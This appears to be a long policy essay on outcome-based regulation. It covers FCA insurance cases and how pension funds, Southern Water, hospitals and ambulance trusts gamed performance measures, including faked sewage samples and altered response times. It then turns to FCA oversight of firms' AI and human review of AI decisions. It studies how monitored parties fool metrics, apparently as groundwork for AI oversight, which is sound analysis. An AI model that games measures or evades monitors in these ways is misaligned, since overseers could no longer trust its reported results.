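The 2022 data support the claim about channels, since insurers paid out only 4.4% of premiums for add-on GAP and 6.9% for stand-alone. But the split between the two may be unreliable. Stand-alone cover made up about three-quarters of premiums in 2022, whereas Brauner and colleagues had found that it made up less than a tenth of sales a few years earlier. Either the market had changed dramatically or firms were classifying their sales differently, in which case dealers may have sold some of the "stand-alone" policies.

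### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness, an accident or the loss of a job. Lenders sold it alongside loans and credit cards, much as dealers sold GAP alongside cars. The FCA says firms have paid more than £38 billion since 2011 to people who complained about how PPI was sold. In its study of add-ons, the FCA noted that the Competition Commission had found that insurers made little profit from PPI and sellers made a great deal, as with GAP.

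Firms sold many of these policies before 2006, when the FCA's predecessor set out its six outcomes for treating customers fairly. They kept selling PPI afterwards, so harm continued to build up even though fair outcomes were now an official aim.

PPI is weaker evidence for the argument than GAP because it largely involved mis-selling. According to the FCA, the regulator's actions over PPI and similar products mostly concerned failures of conduct. Many firms were not following the rules on how to sell, so better enforcement could have prevented much of the harm.

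PPI also shows that a regulator can aim at outcomes without measuring them. As late as 2014, the FCA was concerned that there was "no common or consistent method" for measuring the value of insurance products. A claims ratio published for every lender could have drawn attention to PPI, as it later did to GAP. But identifying the customers who had bought a policy they could never claim on would still have required examining individual sales.

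### Higher prices for loyal customers

For years, many home and motor insurers offered new customers a low price and then raised it at each renewal. They used complex pricing models to identify the people least likely to switch, and charged them more. Customers often didn't know this. The FCA found the pattern, which no single bill would reveal, by comparing prices across customers who had been with their insurers for different lengths of time.

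The FCA published its findings in September 2020, then banned the practice rather than relying on a general duty to be fair. Since January 2022, an insurer renewing a home or motor policy may not charge more than it would charge an equivalent new customer. Supervisors can check compliance with this rule far more easily than they can decide whether a price is fair.

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), also by the FCA's own economists, compared average prices before and after the ban.

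| Difference in average price | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home: how much more existing customers paid | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor: how much more new customers paid | £20.76 | £109.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers almost halved, as the FCA had hoped. In motor insurance, the gap grew to five times its former size. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because existing motor customers are a much lower risk on average and should pay noticeably less than new ones. Before the ban they paid nearly the same, so they were overpaying for the risk they posed. An overseer who checked only whether new and existing customers paid similar prices would have found the motor market fair before the ban and unfair after it.

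The effect on overall prices is less certain. Chan and colleagues estimate that the reforms lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy. Over ten years this would be worth about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had expected £2.5 billion. For home insurance it had expected about £1.7 billion, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect. The ban may have done little to average home prices, or high inflation and other market changes may have hidden an effect.

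The remaining £49 gap in home insurance is also hard to interpret. Existing customers may cost a different amount to insure than new ones, so some gap could be legitimate. FCA supervisors investigated firms whose figures still looked suspicious, and generally concluded that the firm had either made a technical pricing error or could explain why its margins rose the longer customers stayed. Supervisors could use the price data to decide which firms to investigate, but they had to examine how those firms set their prices to find out whether any had broken the rule.

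## How organisations have gamed measures of outcomes

In the insurance cases, the FCA mostly used figures on claims and prices to decide which firms to question. An organisation has a much stronger reason to game a figure when the figure itself triggers a penalty. Pension funds, a water company, hospitals and ambulance services have all faced penalties tied to figures in this way, and their responses ranged from investing cautiously to faking samples.

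### Pension funds that stay close to the benchmark

Australia's compulsory pension system, superannuation, holds about A$4.5 trillion. Many savers never choose a fund or check how theirs is doing. A 2018 government inquiry found that fees were too high and many people were stuck in funds that did badly year after year, according to the Grattan Institute's *Submission to the Treasury review of the YFYS performance test* (2024).

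Since 2021 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has therefore run an annual test that compares each product's investment returns and administration fees with a benchmark. The comparison now covers ten years. A product fails if it falls more than 0.5 percentage points a year below the benchmark. The fund must then tell its members, and after two failures in a row the product can't take new members until it improves.

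The benchmark consists of market indices, weighted to match the fund's own mix of assets. Firstlinks' *Super performance test will destroy viability of some funds* points out that the test therefore measures how well a fund carries out its strategy, not whether the strategy is any good. A fund that kept young people's savings mostly in bonds could pass if it picked its bonds well. An industry critic in Money Management's *YFYS test will lead herd mentality* says that one of the country's top-performing funds could fail.

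The Conexus Institute (2023) argues that because the line is so clear and the consequences of failing are so severe, it is rational for a fund's trustees to make almost certain of passing. The easiest way is to hold roughly the same assets as the benchmark. Suppose a fund expects to beat its benchmark by $\mu$ percentage points a year, and its yearly results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the years are independent, the ten-year average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$. If the results also follow a bell curve, the chance of failing is as follows.

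| Strategy | Expected gain over benchmark ($\mu$) | Yearly variation ($\sigma$) | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest independently | 0.3 | 2.0 | about 10% |
| Stay close to the benchmark | 0 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

The independent strategy is better for members on average, but a trustee who fears losing the business will choose the other one.

Firstlinks, an investment newsletter, predicted this response and expected funds to avoid assets that the test's indices track poorly. Lonsec, an investment research firm, has since reported that funds pay more attention to their distance from the benchmark, are less willing and able to move money between types of asset as markets change, and offer members fewer options. These accounts come from inside the industry and don't measure how much return members lost.

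In 2025, the results of "platform" products, which give savers access to a range of investments through one administrator, were heavily clustered just above the pass mark, according to Morningstar's *2025 Your Future Your Super performance test results*. This was partly because some trustees had paid rebates to members. Vergara's *The super products that failed the latest performance test* reports that APRA told these trustees it expected a lasting improvement in performance. Members keep the rebates, so this is a rare case in which customers gain from an attempt to only just pass a test.

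Failures of APRA's performance test have become much less common. In 2021, 13 of the default products known as MySuper failed (Money Management, *13 MySuper products fail YFYS performance test*). APRA extended the test to more products in 2023, and 96 of the newly covered ones failed (Money Management, *APRA’s performance test sees 96 trustee directed products fail*). Only seven of 563 products failed in 2025 (APRA, 2025), and 12 of 547 failed in 2026 (APRA, 2026).

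Morningstar calculates that the share of members in failed products fell from 1 in 14 in 2021 to almost 1 in 2,500 in 2025. The share rose in 2026, when the one MySuper product that failed had 66,500 of the 15.9 million MySuper accounts, or about 1 in 240, according to APRA's *2026 annual superannuation performance test* (2026).

Whether members gained overall is less clear. APRA credits the test with reducing the number of people in underperforming products, and the Grattan Institute also thinks it has led to better results. Administration fees have kept falling. But products can pass the test and still perform poorly. *7 trustee directed products fail superannuation performance test* (Brownlee, 2025) reports that in 2025, when nearly every product passed, APRA warned that four in ten of the products outside MySuper still showed significant investment underperformance. Trustees can also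 move savings from failed platform products into others that the test doesn't cover, according to SuperGuide.

A small cost to most members could outweigh a large benefit to a few. Suppose all members have equal savings, and the 1 in 14 who were in failed products each gained a percentage point a year. If staying close to the benchmark cost each of the other 13 just 0.08 points a year, that would cancel the gain. People who left the worst products are probably better off, but the effect on members as a whole is uncertain without good estimates of the gain and the cost.

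### Samples that Southern Water prevented

Southern Water treats sewage in the south of England. The Environment Agency issues permits that limit how polluted the water leaving each treatment works can be. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales, sets performance targets with financial penalties.

Some of these penalties rose steeply. One depended on the percentage of the population served by works that met their permit limits. From 2015, the company paid nothing if this was at least 99.9%, but the maximum of £16.8 million a year if it fell to 99.8%.

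Since 2009, sewerage companies have themselves taken many of the samples of water leaving their works. Sometimes too little water is flowing out to sample, perhaps because the works serves a small village and it is mid-afternoon. Under the self-monitoring programme, the works then counted as compliant and nobody had to return for another sample.

Ofwat (2019) found that Southern Water's staff had exploited this rule between 2010 and 2017. They worked out when a sample was due, then took wastewater away by tanker or pumped it back round the works so that there was nothing to sample. Some staff felt under pressure from senior managers to do this. The company later reviewed 584 occasions when there had been no flow and judged that staff had very probably faked 99 of them and probably faked another 71. It then recalculated how many works had failed.

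| Year | Failing works, as first reported | Failing works, counting probable fakes as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 2 | 4 |

These are small numbers out of about 300 works, but Ofwat calculated that the misreporting had saved the company £75 million in penalties. For 2015–16, the company had reported that works serving 100% of the population complied, and had called its results the best in its history. The corrected figure was 97.4%.

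Ofwat decided on a fine of about £37.7 million, or 6.7% of the turnover of the company's wastewater business, then reduced it to £3 million in return for the company agreeing to give customers rebates of about £123 million over five years. Of this, £91.2 million was for the penalties the company had avoided, including an allowance for the delay.

Customers had therefore paid too much and received a worse service than they knew. Many works had poorly maintained screens or storm tanks that were too small. In a sample of ten works, 71% to 80% of spills each year from 2016 to 2018 happened while the site was treating less sewage than its permit required. Ofwat made no finding on how much environmental damage this did.

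The false figures helped to hide the poor maintenance, though the targets didn't cause it. They may have been worse than no figures, because a regulator who sees 100% compliance has little reason to inspect. In 2019 the company put the capital cost of fixing the permit problems it had since found at about £26 million, roughly a third of the penalties it had avoided. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because not all of those problems would have led to a failed sample, but faking samples wasn't obviously cheaper for the company than repairing its equipment.

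Ofwat began investigating after the Environment Agency raised problems with the company's data, and the company found evidence of the fraud when it searched about 3 million emails and attachments to answer Ofwat's questions. The outcome figures had not exposed it. A simple rule requiring a company that finds no flow to return on another day, as companies must under a separate sampling programme, would have made the trick less useful.

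### Readmissions that moved to another category

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals less if too many of their patients come back within 30 days. The government announced the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010 and began the penalties in 2012, at first counting only patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. Soon fewer of these patients were returning as inpatients.

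A hospital can lower its readmission rate without keeping patients healthier by treating those who return "under observation", which may involve a hospital bed but doesn't count as an admission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* reports that these stays doubled for the targeted conditions. When they were left out of the count, readmissions appeared to have fallen by 0.35 percentage points more for the targeted conditions than for others, or about 40,000 hospital stays a year. Including them halved this effect, and it was no longer statistically significant. But observation stays still made up less than 3% of returns to hospital, so hospitals had not moved most of their readmissions into this category.

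The other way is to record more illness. Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect for equally ill patients. Suppose 20 in every 100 patients return, and Medicare expects 18. If staff start writing down every chronic condition, the expected number might rise to 20, and the hospital would escape the penalty with the same patients and care.

In 2011 Medicare began to accept 25 diagnosis codes per claim instead of 10. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found a large and abrupt increase in the measured severity of patients' illness straight afterwards. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* found that allowing for the coding change would shrink the apparent fall in readmissions by 48%.

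But this was mostly not gaming. Medicare changed the form for all hospitals, and a hospital that fills in the extra spaces accurately has done nothing wrong. There are some signs of a more deliberate response. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that between 2012 and 2016, hospitals increasingly used billing codes for patients with major complications, most notably for heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, all of which the programme covered by then. However, the shift could also be explained by the higher payments these codes brought hospitals, at least $1.2 billion in total, or by hospitals' adoption of electronic records at the time.

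It is also unclear how much the penalties changed what hospitals did. Hospitals with many Medicare patients had more to lose, so they would be expected to have cut readmissions more than other hospitals. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no such difference.

The most serious worry is that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed, and that some of them died. *Epidemiology of Geographic Disparities of Myocardial Infarction Among Older Adults* names the programme as one possible cause of declining survival after heart attacks, but does not show that it was responsible. The paper cites earlier studies that found no significant rise in heart attack deaths, but argues that the death rate can hide a change in survival because it also depends on how many people have heart attacks.

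*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* avoids that problem by looking only at patients who had left hospital after a heart attack. It compared their death rate within 30 days of discharge with a projection from earlier trends. The rate was close to the projection for white patients and 1.5 percentage points below it for Black patients. This is evidence against a general rise in deaths after heart attacks, though the projection could be wrong and the result may not hold for heart failure or pneumonia. The programme may have helped patients less than the readmission figures suggest, but it has not been shown to have increased deaths among heart attack patients.

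### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

In the early 2000s, the English health service rated each of its local organisations, called trusts, from zero to three stars. The chief executive of a zero-star trust could expect hostile newspaper coverage and might be fired. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

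The hardest target for ambulance trusts was to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Response time is a step towards the outcome, which is whether the patient survives. The benefit of a quick response also doesn't stop suddenly at eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) cites Scottish data on people whose hearts had stopped and whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes. About 6% survived to leave hospital. The original researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if the ambulance had come within eight minutes, and 10% if it had come within five.

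Normally, the number of calls declines gradually as response time increases. Inspectors found that some trusts had a spike in responses at eight minutes and suspiciously few just after. About a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the eight-minute limit.

The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections improved a trust's results by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Altered times therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Only three trusts met the target in 2000–01, before star ratings, but 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without the ratings, and in 2005–06 their ambulance services still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

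Other kinds of gaming are harder to measure. Each trust decided which calls were potentially life-threatening, and the share of calls put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could get there in time, but the inspectors found firm evidence of this only once. There were also allegations that trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

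Less urgent calls had a separate target that counted for less in the ratings, and the number of trusts meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04, as the multitask model would predict. People with life-threatening emergencies in towns probably got help sooner, while some rural and less urgent patients may have waited longer. The trusts did not report survival, so nobody could use the ratings to tell whether the gains were worth it.

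The practice continued after it was exposed. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors found that between April 2005 and July 2006 its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls.

### Hospital waiting times that did fall

Some hospitals also gamed their targets in ways that hurt patients. Some kept people in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been.

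Examples like these don't show what the targets did on average. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared waits for planned hospital treatment in England with those in Scotland, which did not adopt the English system of sanctions. The English government cut the longest wait it allowed in stages, from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005.

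They found that, relative to Scotland, the policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Between patients who joined a list in 1997–98 and those who joined in 2003–04, the average wait fell by about 15 days in England and rose by 9 days in Scotland. The estimates assume that English waits would have followed the Scottish trend without the targets. Wales and Northern Ireland had trends similar to Scotland's, which makes the assumption more plausible.

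Hospitals seem to have achieved much of this by treating more people. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no sign that hospitals had cut emergency admissions or sent patients home sooner. Waits did not bunch just below the maximum. Death rates within 30 days of treatment fell relative to Scotland, by 0.33 percentage points across all admissions and 2.1 points for heart attacks. The targets may not have caused these falls, since hospitals under more pressure from the targets did not have noticeably different death rates.

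Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists to some extent. They could suspend patients who were not ready for treatment or remove those who no longer needed it, and neither group counted towards the target. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on a hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit unless treated within the next three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more.

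Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals and suspensions were either good management or too few to affect overall results. They admit that their measures of harm are crude. Death rates among treated patients exclude anyone whom a hospital removed from the list and never treated, and they don't capture harms such as loss of sight. Still, this is the best evidence on whether patients were worse off in any of these cases, and it suggests that most people waiting for treatment were better off with the targets.

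### Little sign so far of gaming under the Consumer Duty

There is little evidence of gaming under the Consumer Duty. The closest examples in the FCA's reviews are firms that set themselves easy targets and firms that reported how many product reviews they had finished instead of what the reviews found. A firm might do either to look good or because it doesn't know how to measure outcomes. The most suspicious-looking figure, a claims ratio above 100% for GAP insurance, was an artefact of the pause in sales.

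This may be because firms have less to gain from gaming the Duty. It has no single pass mark, and a poor figure leads to questions from the FCA rather than an automatic fine. A firm that altered its complaint numbers would still have to explain what it had done for its customers.

But firms, unlike Southern Water, choose most of their own measures and thresholds, so they can also pick flattering ones and report them accurately. This would not leave a revealing pattern in the data, such as a spike at eight minutes, and it would be hard to distinguish from poor judgement.

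The Duty has also been in force for less than four years, so any gaming may not have been discovered yet. Southern Water's staff faked samples for about seven years before the company's investigation uncovered it. Firms could also become more tempted to game their figures if the FCA came to rely on a few published measures that it could compare across firms. The FCA already publishes claims ratios for insurance using data from the insurers, some of which have had to correct their figures. Those errors could easily have been careless, but a firm that wanted to mislead the FCA could have submitted false figures in the same way.

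### Which designs went with gaming

| Measure | Who produces the data | Threshold | Penalty | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian pension returns | Regulator calculates the score | 0.5 points below benchmark | Warning to members, then closure to new ones | Safer portfolios, rebates |
| Sewage treatment | Company takes the samples | 99.9% of population, on one measure | Up to £16.8 million a year | Faked absence of flow |
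| US readmissions | Hospitals classify and code patients | Expected rate | Lower payments | Observation stays and fuller coding, motive disputed |
| Ambulance response | Trusts record the times | 75% within eight minutes | Zero stars, managers' jobs | Faster responses, altered times |
| Hospital waits | Hospitals manage the lists | Maximum wait | Zero stars, managers' jobs | More treatment, some removals from lists |

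All five measures had a threshold, and missing it could have serious consequences for the organisation or its managers. The table can suggest which features encourage which kinds of gaming, but not how often measures with these features go wrong, since four of the five were included because people suspected gaming.

The clearest pattern is that the type of gaming depended on who produced the data. Some organisations that recorded their own results falsified them. Australian trustees can't easily invent a market return, so they changed how they invested. Independent data can therefore prevent fraud without preventing gaming, and the remaining gaming may be harder to object to because nobody has broken a rule.

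A sharp threshold gives organisations the most reason to cheat on cases near it. An ambulance trust has reason to alter the record of a nine-minute response but not a 20-minute one, and it gains nothing by arriving in four minutes instead of seven. A threshold can also discourage organisations from improving beyond it. Bevan and Hood recall that Soviet factory managers were careful not to exceed their plans by much, because planners would raise the next year's target. A penalty that rose gradually would give less reason to cheat at any one point, but Southern Water's penalty on the main population measure rose from nothing to the maximum within a tenth of a percentage point.

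Using several measures instead of one does not necessarily prevent gaming. Star ratings drew on about 50 targets and indicators, and Southern Water was assessed on several measures, but the extra measures did not help when one or two decided the penalty. A wider set might help if it covered what organisations were tempted to neglect, such as follow-up appointments for eye patients.

Heavy consequences are the hardest feature to give up because they also seem to have produced the improvements. When the Welsh ambulance service missed its 75% target, the government lowered it to 65% and then 60%, and the service missed those targets too. Bevan and Hamblin argue that people are unlikely to take a system seriously if nobody has a reason to game it, so governments should keep the heavy consequences and plan for gaming from the start.

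Bevan and Hood suggest that auditors could check the underlying data, inspectors could visit and talk to staff, and overseers could keep the timing of checks unpredictable. Southern Water's fraud depended on staff knowing when the next sample was due. These remedies cost money and bring back some of the inspection that outcome measures were supposed to replace. They would also do little about a pension fund that follows its benchmark too closely, because its figures are accurate and its managers aren't concealing anything.

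## Outcome-based rules applied to firms that use AI

The FCA already oversees firms' use of AI by outcomes. According to Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*, the FCA has confirmed that it will not write special rules for AI and describes itself as a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator".

The FCA relies mainly on two sets of existing rules. The Consumer Duty covers what happens to customers, whether a person or a model deals with them. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the executive in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime is closer to process oversight because the FCA judges what the executive did.

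### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose a home insurer buys a language model that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it, and a human handler makes the decision. Neither set of rules mentions such a tool, so the insurer has to work out how the general requirements apply. The table shows one plausible interpretation.

| When | Who | What they should be able to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
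| Before launch | Senior manager for claims | The assistant treats customers fairly, and the firm understands its limits | Tests on past claims, checks on the data behind the model |
| Regularly after launch | Claims team | No group of customers is doing worse without good reason | Rejections, payouts, delays and complaints for each group |
| When a figure looks wrong | Claims team and senior manager | The firm found the cause and put things right | Claim files, logs of what the assistant recommended |
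| At least once a year | Board | The firm is complying with the Duty | Report on customers' outcomes |

The insurer remains responsible even though another company built the model. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, and that poor data is a conduct risk, not just a technical problem. If the model learned from claims under an old policy wording and rejects claims that the new wording covers, the senior manager can't simply blame the supplier.

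As an example of monitoring, suppose human handlers used to reject 10% of claims from every group of customers. The AI assistant leads them to reject slightly fewer claims from most customers, but it misreads descriptions written by those who need help with written English.

| Customers | Claims a year | Rejected before | Rejected with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need help with written English | 1,000 | 100 | 190 |
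| Everyone else | 9,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The overall rejection rate is still 10%, so a board that saw only the average would find nothing wrong. The Duty requires the insurer to compare outcomes between groups, which would reveal the problem. The insurer would then have to reread the rejected claims, because the figures don't show which rejections were mistakes.

The smaller group makes about 83 claims a month, so the insurer would expect about 8 rejections and see about 16. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so a careful insurer could notice it within a month or two. An insurer with a tenth as many claims would need ten times as long, though about the same number of its customers would have been harmed by then. Either firm could have found the fault earlier by running the assistant on past claims and comparing its recommendations with the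 handlers' decisions. Such a test is a procedure that measures outcomes before the assistant can harm anyone.

The test also affects whether the insurer broke the rules. If a prudent insurer would have run it, the harm was foreseeable. If the insurer tested thoroughly and nobody could reasonably have predicted the fault, it may not have broken the Duty by launching the assistant, but it would still have to act once the figures showed a problem.

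### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions and meetings with firms, technology companies, academics, consumer groups and regulators. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the review also used a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison of countries' approaches.

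Mills concludes that the FCA's outcomes-based approach is "the right basis" for supporting safe adoption of AI. Respondents wanted to understand how the system applied to AI, not to change it. This is fairly weak evidence that the approach works. Regulated firms have a reason to prefer familiar rules to extra ones, and Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty. The evidence mostly covers what people expect and want from AI, not how well the Duty has controlled it.

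The review, published in July 2026, makes seven recommendations for the FCA's board to consider:

1. Review the boundary of regulation, starting with general-purpose chatbots that people use for financial decisions.
2. Coordinate better with other regulators on risks that affect the whole system.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and adapt the rules on accountability and consumer protection.
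4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI.
5. Lay the foundations for AI agents that act for customers, including ways to verify an agent's identity and authority.
6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people still deciding when to intervene.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

Mills expects the existing rules to work well while AI supports human decisions. He ranks uses of AI on five levels by how much they leave for the person to do. At the lowest level, a claims handler might ask the assistant to summarise a file. At the fourth, the assistant would prepare a settlement for the handler to approve. At the fifth, it would settle claims itself within set limits while the handler monitored the results. Pressure on the rules builds at the fourth level, and Mills says some of them will have to change as systems approach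 the fifth. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that he expects the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules to be among those that come under increasing pressure.

Some of the difficulties concern the evidence that outcome oversight needs. A customer might agree once to let an agent manage their savings, then lose money through thousands of small decisions before noticing. Personalised pricing can make it hard to tell fair price differences from exploitation. Mills also warns that highly personalised decisions are harder to compare across customers. The insurer in the example found its fault by comparing groups, which would be much harder if every customer had a different policy at a different price.

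Other harms could spread across firms that use the same few models. Suppose 20 small insurers buy the same claims assistant, and each gets ten claims a year for an unusual kind of damage that the assistant often misjudges. No insurer would have enough cases to be sure that something was wrong, and comparing the insurers wouldn't help because they would all make the same mistake. A regulator that pooled all 200 claims and knew how handlers had decided similar ones before would have a much better chance of spotting the problem. This is a good argument for the recommendations on coordination and on the FCA's own use of AI, though pooling only works if firms supply good, comparable data.

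### Results and procedures in the FCA's AI guidance

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, discussions with industry and the AI Lab. One of the Lab's schemes, AI Live Testing, lets firms try systems in real-world conditions with the FCA's support and oversight (FOW, 2026).

The examples focus on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that they also warn about relying too heavily on AI providers. Of these subjects, the Consumer Duty is most directly about results for customers. Governance concerns who makes and checks decisions. Resilience is partly about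 a result, whether the service keeps running, but a firm has to prepare for failures that haven't happened yet, so much of its evidence will be plans and tests.

In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone says insurers will need different controls for different uses of AI. He thinks these controls matter most where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. A claims assistant would inform such decisions.

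The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. It sets out what the regulator expects of companies whose AI agents can, for example, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. The table sorts the main expectations, as reported in Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

| Expectation | Result or procedure? |
|---|---|
| Avoid foreseeable harm and support customers' financial objectives | Mainly result |
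| Give customers the information they need | Both, since customers also have to understand it |
| Understand how autonomous a system is and what risks it creates | Procedure |
| Have controls for those risks in real time and under stress | Procedure |
| Work out how to recognise a customer's AI agent, and what the customer has allowed it to do | Procedure |
| Check whether the product needs the FCA's authorisation | Procedure |
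| Give clear disclaimers about the limits of AI-generated advice | Procedure |

Most of these expectations concern how a firm manages its AI, even though the FCA calls its approach outcomes-focused. Overseeing how AI is managed makes sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a customer's money to the wrong person, because a firm that waits for bad results will often act too late.

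Mills also favours procedures for important decisions, such as whether to pay a claim or make a loan. Firms should test a system before launch and monitor it afterwards, since a model can become less reliable as products and customers' behaviour change. They may need records that explain why they treated one customer differently from another. They also have to decide when a person must approve a decision, what that person should see, and how to record any challenge.

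Mills cautions that human review is not a simple safeguard, because reviewers may be overloaded, lack information or trust the model too readily. A handler who clicks "approve" 300 times a day would satisfy a rule requiring human approval but would probably catch few mistakes. The insurer could test the review procedure by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the handlers reject. This would measure the procedure's outcome, and would be more useful than measuring the share of decisions with a signature.

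### The criticism that the FCA waits for harm

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the existing rules apply to AI.

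The FCA had already defended its approach in its evidence to the Committee. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA planned to keep relying on existing rules, including the Duty and senior managers' accountability. After the Committee's report, the FCA promised further guidance but still held that AI does not need its own rulebook. The October examples came out before the Committee's deadline.

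Mills gives a reason not to rush into writing rules. Developers released more than 20 leading models between late 2025, when he began his review, and July 2026, so a detailed rule about how one kind of model works could be out of date before it came into force.

The Committee's criticism is partly fair. The Duty doesn't allow firms to wait for harm they could foresee. But it depends heavily on firms' own monitoring, which the FCA found weak in many cases. Even good monitoring can't detect an unforeseen fault until some customers have had bad results. That may be acceptable for a claims assistant, because an insurer can reopen a wrongly rejected claim and pay it. It is much less acceptable if an agent invests someone's pension badly for 20 years, or if a fault in a popular model affects many firms at once. Regulators may also fail to act promptly on problems they detect, as the FCA's slow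 response to GAP insurance showed.

Many firms want the FCA to be clearer without writing fixed rules. TheCityUK, an industry body, asks in *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* for "targeted clarity" on how the Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially when unregulated technology companies supply part of the system. Some of its members would like non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others want further clarification only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem.

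The October examples are close to what the first group asked for but, like the FCA's earlier examples of good practice, they could become a checklist. In the LawFuel article, Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny of firms' use of AI. It advises firms to compare each use with the good and poor practices and be ready to produce evidence.

### Requiring firms to manage their own AI risks

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, argue that regulators should require firms to identify and manage the risks of their own AI systems, with continuing human oversight. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for regulators to set fixed limits, which they compare to guardrails on a road. They compare their own approach to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but protects people only if somebody keeps hold of it.

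This is the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer recommended for varied firms whose results are costly to measure. Much of the FCA's guidance on AI already resembles this approach, since it calls for firms to understand their systems, set controls and keep checking them. The main difference is that the Duty also requires firms to monitor what happens to customers, so they can check whether the management is working.

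Under management-based rules, a firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Outcome data could help with this familiar weakness. An insurer with a thorough policy on fair claims handling would still have to explain why it rejects twice as many claims from one group as from another. The data are less useful for rare disasters, because a firm with careless controls may have years of good results before one happens. For those risks, a regulator has to judge the controls themselves.

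### Whether the approach has caught a harm caused by AI

There appears to be no published case of Consumer Duty monitoring uncovering harm that AI caused to customers. The closest report is Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, in which lawyers warn of enforcement over failings in the use of AI that the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. This is evidence that the FCA is checking how firms use AI, but not that outcome data revealed harm to customers, because a firm can have poor controls without having harmed anyone.

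There may have been few problems for outcome monitoring to detect so far. Mills cites survey evidence that more than half of the responding firms are piloting or using AI agents, but mostly for limited tasks and under human oversight. Firms may also have found and fixed problems without announcing them.

The data may also show a harm without showing that AI caused it. If a faulty assistant made an insurer reject more claims, the acceptance rate in the FCA's published figures might fall, but those figures would not separate the assistant's effect from that of a stricter policy or a stormy winter. To isolate it, the insurer would need its own records of which claims the assistant had handled.

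The older case of insurers that overcharged loyal customers is more encouraging. It shows that outcome data can expose harm from automated decisions, since complex pricing models had picked out those customers. But the insurers wanted the models to do this, and a harm that a firm neither intended nor understood could be harder to trace.

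## How far the experience with firms carries over to AI training

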